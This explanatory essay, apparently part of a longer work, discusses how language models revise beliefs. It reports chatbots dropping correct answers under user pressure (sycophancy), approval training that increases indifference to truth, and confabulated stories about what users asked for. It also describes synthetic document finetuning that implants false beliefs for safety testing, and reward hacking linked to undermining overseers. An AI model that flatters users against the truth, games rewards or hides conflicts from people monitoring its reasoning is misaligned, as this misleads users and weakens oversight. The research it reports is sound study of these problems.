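Byrnes thinks that an AI as capable as a human scientist would probably have some of this bias. He doubts that an AI could do original science without directing its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, and if it can do these things, its desires can influence the choice. He classed GPT-4 as unable to do them, but today's research agents choose their own searches and experiments, so they can at least partly. His argument does not establish how strong the bias would be, and a small one might do little harm.

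His remedies for people act on the same mechanism. People can make being wrong less painful, for example by not building their identity around their opinions. They can also learn to take pride in looking for their own mistakes, which is easier if they spend time with others who admire the habit. He expects a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the value of accurate beliefs and develop such habits by itself.

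A reader suggested training AI systems to do well in forecasting tournaments, where the best systems already match leading human forecasters. Byrnes liked this goal as one of a system's motives, but not as its only one.

Another reader doubted that the bias is fundamental. The reader argued that people are not very good at simulating imagined situations and can only partly adjust their reactions to a thought. An AI, by contrast, might have a setting that makes the thought of failure attractive while it looks for faults and unattractive while it plans. Byrnes replied, without much confidence, that looking for faults and planning are probably too mixed up to separate in the program. He added that an agent has to decide how much time to spend on each, which requires a common scale of value. He thought a working version would end up much like an AI with good habits.

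A third reader objected that people often find it easy to imagine things going wrong. Byrnes had already discussed the example of a parent who can't stop picturing accidents when a child is late home. He explains that anxiety keeps the parent's attention on the subject involuntarily, however unpleasant the thoughts are. This is an exception to his rule that appealing thoughts drive the search, and it suggests another design, in which an AI's attention would return to unresolved conflicts automatically, whether or not the system was motivated to resolve them.

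## Chatbots that give up correct answers under pressure

In Byrnes's theory, one part of the brain learns from prediction errors and another learns from reward. Developers of language models apply both kinds of learning to the same network, first training it to predict text and then, usually, to give answers that people like. The second kind of training can work against the first, and many chatbots will answer a question correctly and then take the answer back when the user objects.

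### Two ways for a language model to revise

A language model can revise its answers slowly, through changes to its weights, or quickly, through what it reads in a conversation. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to text. In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of Spain is", the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.6, and the next word is "Madrid". The penalty is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make such penalties smaller, and repeats this for an enormous number of words.

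This penalty is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its probabilities match how often each word actually follows. That makes it accurate about text, but not necessarily about the world. If most of the passages repeated a misprint from an old atlas, the model would learn the misprint. But writers who are wrong tend to make different mistakes, while those who are right agree, so keeping track of the facts usually helps a model predict what people write.

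Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. In a conversation, the model's input is everything written so far, so each new sentence can change what it is likely to write next. If a user mentions that the wind gauge has jammed, the model can stop relying on the gauge in its next reply. The revision lasts only while that sentence remains in the input. If a user persuades a chatbot that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that doesn't change what it tells the next user, unless the developers later train on the conversation.

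### Why training on approval can reward agreement

The best-known method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second network learns to predict their choices, so that it can score any answer.
3. The training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

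Unlike a proper score, approval depends on what the rater thinks is true rather than on what is true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that the answer to a question is A. If raters always prefer the answer they already believe, the expected approval for A is the probability that the rater believes A, regardless of the model's credence. Raters are well informed on most questions, so this usually makes little difference. But if the user has just insisted that the answer is B, and the rater sympathises with the user, the model will earn more approval by saying B.

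Researchers call a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users sycophancy. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy throughout the RLHF-trained models they tested and thought the likely cause was that raters prefer agreeable answers. Sycophancy differs from wireheading because nobody tampers with the reward. The raters really do approve of the answers, and the mistake is to reward the model for getting their approval.

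### What happens when a user objects

A sensible system would take objections into account, since people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose that users dispute one in ten of a model's correct answers and four in ten of its wrong ones. An objection is then four times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A model that was 95 per cent confident should lower its confidence to about 83 per cent, but keep its answer unless the user gives a reason.

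*Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023) reports a test in which each model answered 80 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and was then asked, "Are you sure?" ChatGPT changed 66 of its answers. It abandoned 40 of its 50 correct answers and fixed only 14 of its 30 mistakes, so its score fell from 50 to 24. GPT-4 failed in the opposite way by changing none of its answers, which preserved 72 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. GPT-4 did far better on this exam, but a model that never changes its answers cannot learn from a user who is right.

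In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a much larger study of what AI models say about the climate. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and a few even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

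About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence. This timing matters more than the total number of changes, because a model that gives way to fabricated evidence may be updating reasonably on false information, especially if it cannot look up the source. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, quotes Leona Verdadero, the lead author at UNESCO, who attributes the changes to a tendency to follow the user's preferences. The result fits that explanation, but researchers would have to compare the same models before and after approval training to confirm that the training creates this tendency.

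The published figures also don't show whether the models differ. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. He therefore held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate and the same three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT yielded, after he said he was a scientist. So few conversations are weak evidence of how the three compare, but they suggest that some current products are firmer than the average in the UNESCO study.

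A University of Arizona team tested how chatbots respond when a user keeps repeating a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Repetition by the same person adds almost no evidence, just as NARS must not count one sighting of a swan twice. Depending on the model, the chatbots agreed with the false statement in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of responses, according to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. The seven models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5), according to the University of Arizona's news release, *Study* (2026). GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least.

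All seven models gave way more easily on obscure topics. That is partly reasonable, since a system with less information about a subject should be easier to persuade. The models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation and which is harder to justify. Baltag and Smets's pollster also went back and forth for ever, but his rumour meant something different each time he changed his mind, whereas these models were given the same claim each time.

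### Pressure on beliefs that hardly anyone doubts

Sokol and colleagues chose five false claims that almost everyone would reject: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. In each conversation, the model first rejects the claim. The tester then picks from four kinds of argument based on the model's replies: appealing to a relationship with the model, raising general doubts about knowledge, exploiting something the model has already conceded, or arguing about the rules of the argument itself. None of these is evidence about the claim. The model counts as giving way if it endorses the falsehood or openly suspends judgement.

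For each of the five truths, the researchers found conversations in which models gave it up. Some models accepted that Barcelona is Spain's capital after the tester had established that the two were friends and that friends trust each other. GPT-4o at first firmly defended the Moon landing. The tester then got it to admit that its convictions were only statistical outputs of its training, and argued that it therefore couldn't be sure. GPT-4o ended by calling the tester's view "reasonable", without quite asserting it. Some models stated that the Earth is flat after the tester pointed out that they could not personally check their authoritative sources.

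Some of these conversations are worse examples of belief revision than others. A person who has just read Descartes might also briefly suspend judgement about arithmetic. But general doubts about sources don't favour a flat Earth over a round one, so they can't justify asserting that it is flat, and friendship is irrelevant to where the Spanish government sits. The conversations were also designed to find a way to make the model give in and ended once one worked, so they cannot show how often models would give way in ordinary use.

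A chatbot that keeps its answer under pressure may still be bad at revising its beliefs. Sokol and colleagues define core beliefs partly as those the believer protects even when unable to answer a challenge, and note that people often do this by making up excuses. An AGM agent would get the same effect by ranking a belief as highly entrenched, which is useful if the belief is true and harmful otherwise. Belief in the Moon landing deserves protection because many independent records support it, and a model that defended it for that reason could also identify what sort of discovery should lead it to revise the belief.

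Newer models appear to resist pressure better. Sokol and colleagues compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors available in February 2026. Some of the successors held out longer or rejected arguments that had worked on earlier models, but they still weren't reliable. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested how nine leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, responded to pressure. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked to some extent on all nine, and social pressure affected some. The Arizona results are the least informative about current systems, because the seven models tested are all old now.

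### Consistency with Bayes' rule

Besides keeping a correct answer when a user wrongly disagrees, a model has to revise its beliefs when the evidence is good, and by the right amount. Imran and colleagues tested the amount of revision by comparing each model with its own probabilities. In one example, the model predicts how someone will complete the sentence "My favourite author is", with Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as possible endings. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

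Bayes' rule relates three quantities that the researchers can read off separately. The prior odds are how much more probable the model finds "Jane Austen" than "William Shakespeare" before it reads the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable it finds the sentence about social observers from a lover of Austen than from a lover of Shakespeare. The posterior odds are the odds on Austen after it has read the evidence. For a perfect Bayesian,

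log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

Across 6,460 such comparisons, the two sides of this equation were correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. The correlation rose from 0.48 in a version of GPT-2 with 140 million weights to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion. But all the models changed their odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, the Qwen model's odds changed on average by a bit less than half as much as they should have, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten would have multiplied them by about three.

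These models had learned only to predict text, with no approval training, and were much smaller than today's leading systems. The test also concerns sentences about a speaker's tastes, and Imran and colleagues are unsure whether the probability of a sentence is a good measure of a belief that guides action. Still, without approval training, the models' typical error was to learn too little from new information.

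### The weight of what a model already thinks

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an outside source suggests an answer to a model that already leans towards one. In one example the question is 4 × 28 + 15, which makes 127, and a calculator reports 137. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gave to an answer y beforehand, and p(y) the probability it gives afterwards. Their law is

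p(y) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp φ(y)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The tilt, φ(y), is the push that the evidence gives to the suggested answer, and it is zero for every other answer. The exponent w, which Kawada and Kellis write as 1 + a, is the weight of the model's earlier view. A rational receiver has w = 1, so it multiplies its earlier odds by the strength of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. That strength depends only on the source's reliability and the kinds of mistakes the source tends to make.

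Suppose the model's initial odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 127, and the calculator is right only 80 per cent of the time. When the answer is 127 and the calculator makes a mistake, it shows 137 one time in ten. It would show 137 with probability 0.8 if 137 were right, and with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if 127 were right, so its reading of 137 favours that answer by 40 to 1.

| Weight w | Earlier odds for 127, as the model counts them | Odds after the report |
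|---|---|---|
| 1 (rational) | 100 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for 127 |
| 0.65 | 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 for 137 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 for 137 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 to 1 | 16 to 1 for 137 |

Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems like this one. A model with any weight in that range would abandon the right answer in this example, even though it had judged the calculator's reliability correctly. Across all twelve models and eight subjects in the full study, including genetics and quantum mechanics, every weight was below 1. These results are compatible with Imran and colleagues' finding, since a system can give too little weight both to its earlier view and to the evidence.

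A weight below 1 can be justified if a model is overconfident. For example, if a model is right only nine times in ten when its credence is 99 per cent, a weight of 0.48 would turn its odds of 99 to 1 into the 9 to 1 that its record supports. These models also gave their own view more weight when a user suggested a number than when a tool returned the same one, which complicates the explanation that they give in out of sycophancy.

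Overconfidence cannot explain another finding. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a suggested answer and, in separate trials, to solve the problem with the suggestion in front of them. On logic puzzles, models adopted between 93 and 100 per cent of the invalid answers they had correctly rejected when checking. One model adopted every invalid answer when solving, even though it had rejected them all when checking.

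This resembles the failure that Haugeland's account predicts, in which a system goes ahead despite a conflict it could have pointed out if asked. The models could detect the error, but nothing in the task made them do so. But a habit of checking before answering might remove much of the problem, whether or not the system cares about anything. Models were more likely to act on a rejection when the check was easy, and longer deliberation reduced the number of bad answers one model adopted.

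### Good tools and bad revisions

In practice much of a model's evidence comes from tools. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, compared the answers that models gave alone with the answers they gave after running Python code or consulting Wikipedia. They describe the revision with a number λ between 0 and 1, which they call the authority of the tool:

new log-odds = old log-odds + λ × (log-odds suggested by the tool's output − old log-odds)

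With λ = 0 the model ignores the tool, and with λ = 1 it defers completely. If the model's confidence in the correct answer is already higher than the tool can be expected to support, any λ above zero makes things worse on average. But the correct answer isn't available to the model, so it has to use its own confidence as a guide.

For their main model, tools usually helped. In about 71,000 cases, the tool's output supported the right answer at least as strongly as the model already did. The model's credence in that answer then rose by 23 percentage points on average, and it switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 0.5 per cent of cases. In about 14,000 other cases, the model had started out more confident than the tool's output warranted, and it switched from right to wrong in 15.2 per cent of them. Some of that difference would arise anyway, because a credence that starts high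 has further to fall. Zhao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the size of the changes among the cases. Depending on how they shuffled, chance alone would have produced a switch from right to wrong in 6 to 10 per cent of these cases, which leaves a real effect of moderate size.

Often the error does not come from the tool. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The best option gave both the number, 98,770, and an equivalent formula, and the model was 99 per cent confident in it. Python confirmed that both were correct. The model then switched to an option that gave only the number, because a single number seemed more direct, and was just as confident in that.

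In another experiment, the researchers took misleading clues that had previously proved harmful and presented each in several ways. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned a correct and confident answer 50 per cent of the time when presented as a tool's output and 44 per cent when presented as background text. The rate was 69 per cent with an invitation to reflect and 19 per cent with a warning not to give the tool too much authority. The rates are high because the researchers had selected harmful clues, but the differences between them are informative. A tool may deserve more trust than an unsourced remark, but an invitation to reflect contains no evidence about the answer, so a model that weighed only evidence would not treat it as a hint to change.

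### Losing one reason out of two

Doyle's truth maintenance system handles a case that is hard for language models, in which a conclusion loses one of its supports but keeps another. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) gives a simple example. A candidate with priority gets the job, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model correctly chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority without saying that it was false, which AGM theory calls a contraction. B should still get the job because B has the highest score.

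Ten models with publicly available weights answered every such question correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer needed to change but only 46.7 per cent when it needed to stay the same. Some of their written reasoning explains the pattern. When the user withdrew a candidate's priority, the model excluded that candidate altogether and picked the better of the other two. This gives the right answer exactly when the answer should change. Doyle's program would not make this mistake, because it keeps a conclusion as long as at least one justification for it holds.

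Having the models write out brief reasoning raised their accuracy in the second kind of case to 74.5 per cent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. Further training on examples helped a lot on the same kind of problem, but the gains on other problems were smaller and less consistent. The imbalance also appeared on two tests of logical reasoning. It was reversed on a test of keeping track of changing situations, where models more often failed to change an answer that had become wrong. The largest of the ten models had 32 billion weights, so leading systems may well do better.

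Nobody in these conversations disagrees with the model or claims to be an expert. Some of what looks like flattery in the pressure experiments could therefore be a reasoning mistake, in which the model treats any challenge to an answer as a reason to abandon it. Changing what raters reward would address flattery, but a model that makes this mistake needs practice in telling whether a conclusion still holds after it loses one of the reasons for it.

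### A changed belief or only changed words

A chatbot that concedes that the Earth is flat might have become less confident that the Earth is round because it took the user's word as evidence. Or it might have stayed just as confident and agreed only to please the user. It might also have had no settled belief, only a tendency to give different answers in different conversations.

Its weights are the same in all three cases, and in a new conversation it will usually say again that the Earth is round. So what it learned in training survives, and any change happens within the conversation. An experiment described in Stuff (2026) suggests that a model can change what it says without changing its underlying judgement. A model first wrote some true and false statements about a film or a book, and then, in a separate conversation, judged which were false. Later a researcher casually mentioned one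 of the false ones, for instance by claiming to love a scene that doesn't exist. Models often went along with claims they had identified as false.

A person might do this out of politeness while knowing that there was no such scene. Researchers can look inside a model to find out whether something similar is happening. Kawada and Kellis found that they could read from the internal activity of one model, Llama, whether it had judged a suggested answer to be valid. Changing that internal judgement hardly affected which answer Llama gave, but it did affect the answer given by another model, Gemma. Gemma's judgement was therefore a better candidate for a belief by the criterion of use, which requires a system to rely on a belief in producing its output. Because the models differ, no single conclusion will cover all chatbots.

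A chatbot's later behaviour is further evidence of whether its belief has changed. Suppose it has conceded that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the user then asks it to address a letter to the Spanish prime minister's office. If it writes "Madrid", the concession changed little beyond what it said at the time. It is much closer to having a new belief if it writes "Barcelona", books a train there and revises what it says about the Spanish parliament. Schwitzgebel would describe many intermediate cases as "in-between believing".

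The distinction affects how much we can learn about belief revision from the pressure experiments. If a chatbot keeps its credence but says what the user wants to hear, the fault is dishonesty, and its beliefs are no worse than before. But dishonesty and a change of belief are hard to separate in a language model, because its earlier replies are part of its input, so a concession made to please the user can become a premise for the next answer. Sokol and colleagues' testers took advantage of this when they held models to earlier admissions about the limits of knowledge and applied those admissions to arithmetic.

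### The charge of indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) that chatbots neither believe nor lie. They used Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it has the desired effect, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. They argued that a chatbot's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, so its correct answers and its errors come from the same indifference to truth. They called this soft bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive. They thought that whether chatbots also produce the stronger, intentional kind depends on whether they have intentions at all.

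*Machine Bullshit* (2025) turned the charge into a measurement. It compares a model's internal estimate that a statement is true with whether the model asserts it. If r is the correlation between the two across many statements, then

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

An assistant that called cameras waterproof regardless of its own estimates would score about 1, while one that said so only of cameras it believed were waterproof would score close to 0. A consistent liar would also score close to 0, because its assertions depend on its estimates just as closely but in reverse, which is why the formula ignores the sign of r. The researchers measured two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human approval, and found that the training made them systematically more indifferent to truth.

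This is better evidence about the effect of approval than the pressure experiments, because it compares the same models with and without the training. It also counts against part of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument. If approval training makes a model more indifferent to truth, the model must have been less indifferent when it had only learned to predict text. Its indifference is then a matter of degree and depends on what its developers reward.

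Another reply is that the definition of soft bullshit covers too much. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody thinks its answers are bullshit. Defenders of the charge can say that the calculator's designers cared about truth and built it to give correct answers. But developers can also try to make a chatbot give true answers, and then the complaint is about how well they have succeeded.

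In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers permitted lying, models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Encouragingly, instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote a conspiracy. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies at all. Costello and colleagues also quote a review that found that fears of a "bullshit generator" had not come true for widely discussed science.

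An instruction of this kind can work only if the model can already tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones fairly well. That ability doesn't show that the model wants to be accurate, since a good liar needs it too. The models followed the truth or argued against it depending on what they were told to do.

A high score on the bullshit index would not prove a link between revising beliefs and caring about truth. The index measures how far a model's assertions depart from its own estimates, not how those estimates change. A model could tell every customer what they wanted to hear and still update its estimates correctly on new evidence. To show that indifference to truth damages belief revision itself, critics would need evidence that approval training also makes the estimates worse, or that models come to rely on what they said to please people.

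## Language models trained to believe false facts

Researchers now deliberately train language models to believe false facts. Unlike a falsehood that a user persuades a chatbot to accept in one conversation, a falsehood trained into the model's weights affects every conversation. These experiments bear on the argument that a capable AI would notice that such a belief was false and discard it.

### How researchers implant a belief

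The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers choose a false claim, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). They describe a world in which the claim is true, including supporting reasons and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of varied textbook passages, news articles and academic papers that presuppose the claim. The researchers then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, a process similar to the first stage of ordinary training.

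Researchers train language models to believe false facts mainly for safety research. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model might behave well only because it has noticed that researchers are testing it, so researchers would like to convince it that they aren't. Researchers have also used implanted beliefs to tempt models into revealing bad intentions, and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. These uses all require the model to really believe what it has learned.

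In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the subject constantly. They compared the results with those of two methods that take less computation. Prompting puts a persuasive case for the claim in the model's instructions, and model editing adjusts the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

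### Three tests of belief

The first test was generality, meaning whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For the claim about cakes, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models usually applied the implanted claim after document training or prompting, but rarely after model editing. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions roughly as well but was much less likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

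The researchers compared how robust false beliefs were after document training and after prompting. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept the belief and often tried to persuade the second model.

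Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before answering. It changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes, but still answered 450°F.

The last test applied a probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, to the model's internal activity. The probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But prompting also fooled the probe, even though prompted models gave up their claims under pressure, so fooling it is not enough to establish belief. The researchers then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model implanted with 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained it on examples of implanted claims and ordinary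 facts, and tested it on claims it had not seen. It recognised most of the false claims.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief usually survive challenges? | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In two cases out of five |
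| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

The fact that a probe can detect the implanted false facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording.

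A model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably say that the model held two beliefs in separate stores, as David Lewis did about the direction of Nassau Street.

### Learning from documents marked as false

The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training was a good predictor of whether it would come to believe the claim, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. A Bayesian would expect something like this, since an improbable claim needs stronger evidence. But a Bayesian would also consider how reliable the evidence is, and the models did this badly. It made no clear difference whether the claims were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody.

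Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notices weakened the models' belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims. When the researchers asked the models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not.

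AGM theory requires an agent to accept any new sentence it receives, and training on documents comes close to making a model do the same. The training program adjusts the weights to make the text more probable, regardless of what the model would conclude about the text if asked. A reader who cares about truth can put down a book she knows is propaganda, but a model can't refuse to be trained on a document. Its failure to reject the documents is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't care about truth. How it treats the belief after training is better evidence of whether it cares.

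In one version of the experiment, the model did not come to believe the false claim. The researchers trained it on conversations in which its instructions labelled the claim false and told it to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model went back to giving the true answer. They suspect that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

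### A belief that did not guide later learning

A belief should also affect what its holder learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before anyone can check its output. Models that learn to cheat this way can also misbehave in other ways, such as undermining the people who oversee them. Telling them during training that cheating is acceptable in this case largely prevents the other misbehavior, presumably because cheating then no longer suggests bad character.

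Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with an implanted belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The belief passed versions of Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests, and the model was also more approving of its own cheating. Jose and Stastny then gave the model programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating gave it an advantage.

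Models with the implanted belief still behaved badly in ways beyond cheating, and did so more than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the instruction. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. In a further experiment, the documents linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, and the model adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can add a new association but does not easily override an old one.

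Whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values, so the result may not apply to factual beliefs, such as those about oven temperatures. But it is evidence that the behavioural tests are not enough to establish what a model believes, because the model defended the new belief in debate while an older association still seemed to determine what it learned from its own behaviour.

### Why it is hard to change one belief

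Almost any fact bears on others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* notes that a model that learns a new planet was discovered in 2025 should also expect astronomy textbooks to change in 2026. Often it is unclear which other beliefs should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, planets obeying Newton's laws of motion could not keep stable orbits. A model that accepts the inverse cube law must change its beliefs about motion, suppose that something else holds the planets in place, or deny that the Earth has circled the Sun for billions of years. As with the black swan, logic alone does not determine which belief to give up.

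Researchers who write whole documents can describe the world they have in mind, but model editing works one sentence at a time. To use it, Slocum and colleagues broke their descriptions into single statements, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%". Without more context, the model could not connect this statement with the others about the same vote, but adding context made the edit less precise, because it then altered what the model associated with the whole phrase instead of just its subject.

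A change can also spread to beliefs that should stay the same. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens because a model uses the same internal computation for many similar cases. They trained seven models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, to label numbers. In the first stage, even numbers and multiples of 5 were "positive" and multiples of 3 were "negative", but the examples included no multiples of 4. The models generally extended the even-number rule to multiples of 4. In the second stage, they taught the models that multiples of 4 are negative, while repeating examples of the original groups.

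Most models learned the exception, but they also began to mislabel other even numbers. They made fewer new mistakes on multiples of 5, which had the same label as even numbers but belonged to a different rule, so a general tendency to say "negative" doesn't fully explain the mistakes.

The hypothesis can be put in simple terms. Suppose one component of the network supports the answer "positive" for even numbers. Its contribution for a given number is

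contribution = a × φ

where a is how strongly the number activates the component and φ is what the component adds when fully active. Let a be 0.9 for 14 and 0.8 for 16. If training lowers φ by 1 to correct the answer for 16, the support for "positive" falls by 0.8 for 16 but by 0.9 for 14, whose label was right. To spare 14, the model has to change which numbers activate the component, or handle 16 somewhere else.

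The shared components that make revision difficult also let the models generalise from a few dozen examples. Doyle's truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each conclusion separately, so it can withdraw one conclusion without changing similar ones, but it also learns nothing from similarities between cases. Park and Choi's evidence is indirect, since they observed the models' answers and did not identify the shared components. Their task is also much simpler than revising a picture of the world.

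Implanted beliefs seem to cause a similar spillover. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could still tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from things with made-up names, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at this. They also trained one model on documents about many false claims, each preceded by a label stating the claim. That model kept most of its ability, perhaps because it had learned to accept a falsehood only when the label was present.

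### Inventing reasons for a false belief

Sutradhar and Roger built the labelled model so that they could give it a new falsehood just by writing it in the label. The model treated such a claim as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 other claims, and 86 per cent after 10,000. It sometimes added to what the label said, citing authorities that didn't exist and dismissing the truth as outdated. It gave in to repeated objections more easily than models trained on a single claim.

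In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered six reasoning models internally so that they misidentified what a user had asked for. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might believe the subject was quarks. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99 per cent of the haikus were about the wrong subject.

Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true subject, only 3 per cent of the haikus were about that subject alone. Ou read one model's reasoning closely and found that it sometimes explained the conflict by making up a story about the user. When one user asked for a haiku about quarks, the model reasoned that the user had started with quarks and then switched to antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. Such stories appeared in 8 per cent of cases after a vague warning that something was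 wrong, and in 46 per cent after a warning that named the true subject. The average across all the warnings was 29 per cent, and in the remaining cases the model simply asserted the false belief.

People do something similar. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, which Ou cites, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and handed participants the one they had not chosen, and many then explained why they had chosen it.

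The model had the true request in front of it but told stories that explained it away. This removed the conflict by a trick, like the bookkeeper who enters the missing forty pounds under "sundries". The result is weak evidence about how models treat false beliefs in general, because the belief was about a request rather than the world, and the models had only 7 to 32 billion weights. Ou had also interfered with how the models read their instructions, which may have left them unable to check the belief properly. The finding is more worrying for people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, because a model can discuss a conflict at length without making any real attempt to resolve it.

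### Whether capable systems correct themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI would not keep believing that the Earth is flat, because too much else depends on it. The experiments partly support them, since the beliefs that broke down most often contradicted basic knowledge, and those beliefs also have the most consequences. Sutradhar and Roger expect that falsehoods could become harder to implant in more capable models, which have firmer prior beliefs and are better at detecting conflicts.

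So far, though, more capable models have not clearly been better at resisting implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The method worked especially well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. Teaching a model about the method beforehand didn't protect it either.

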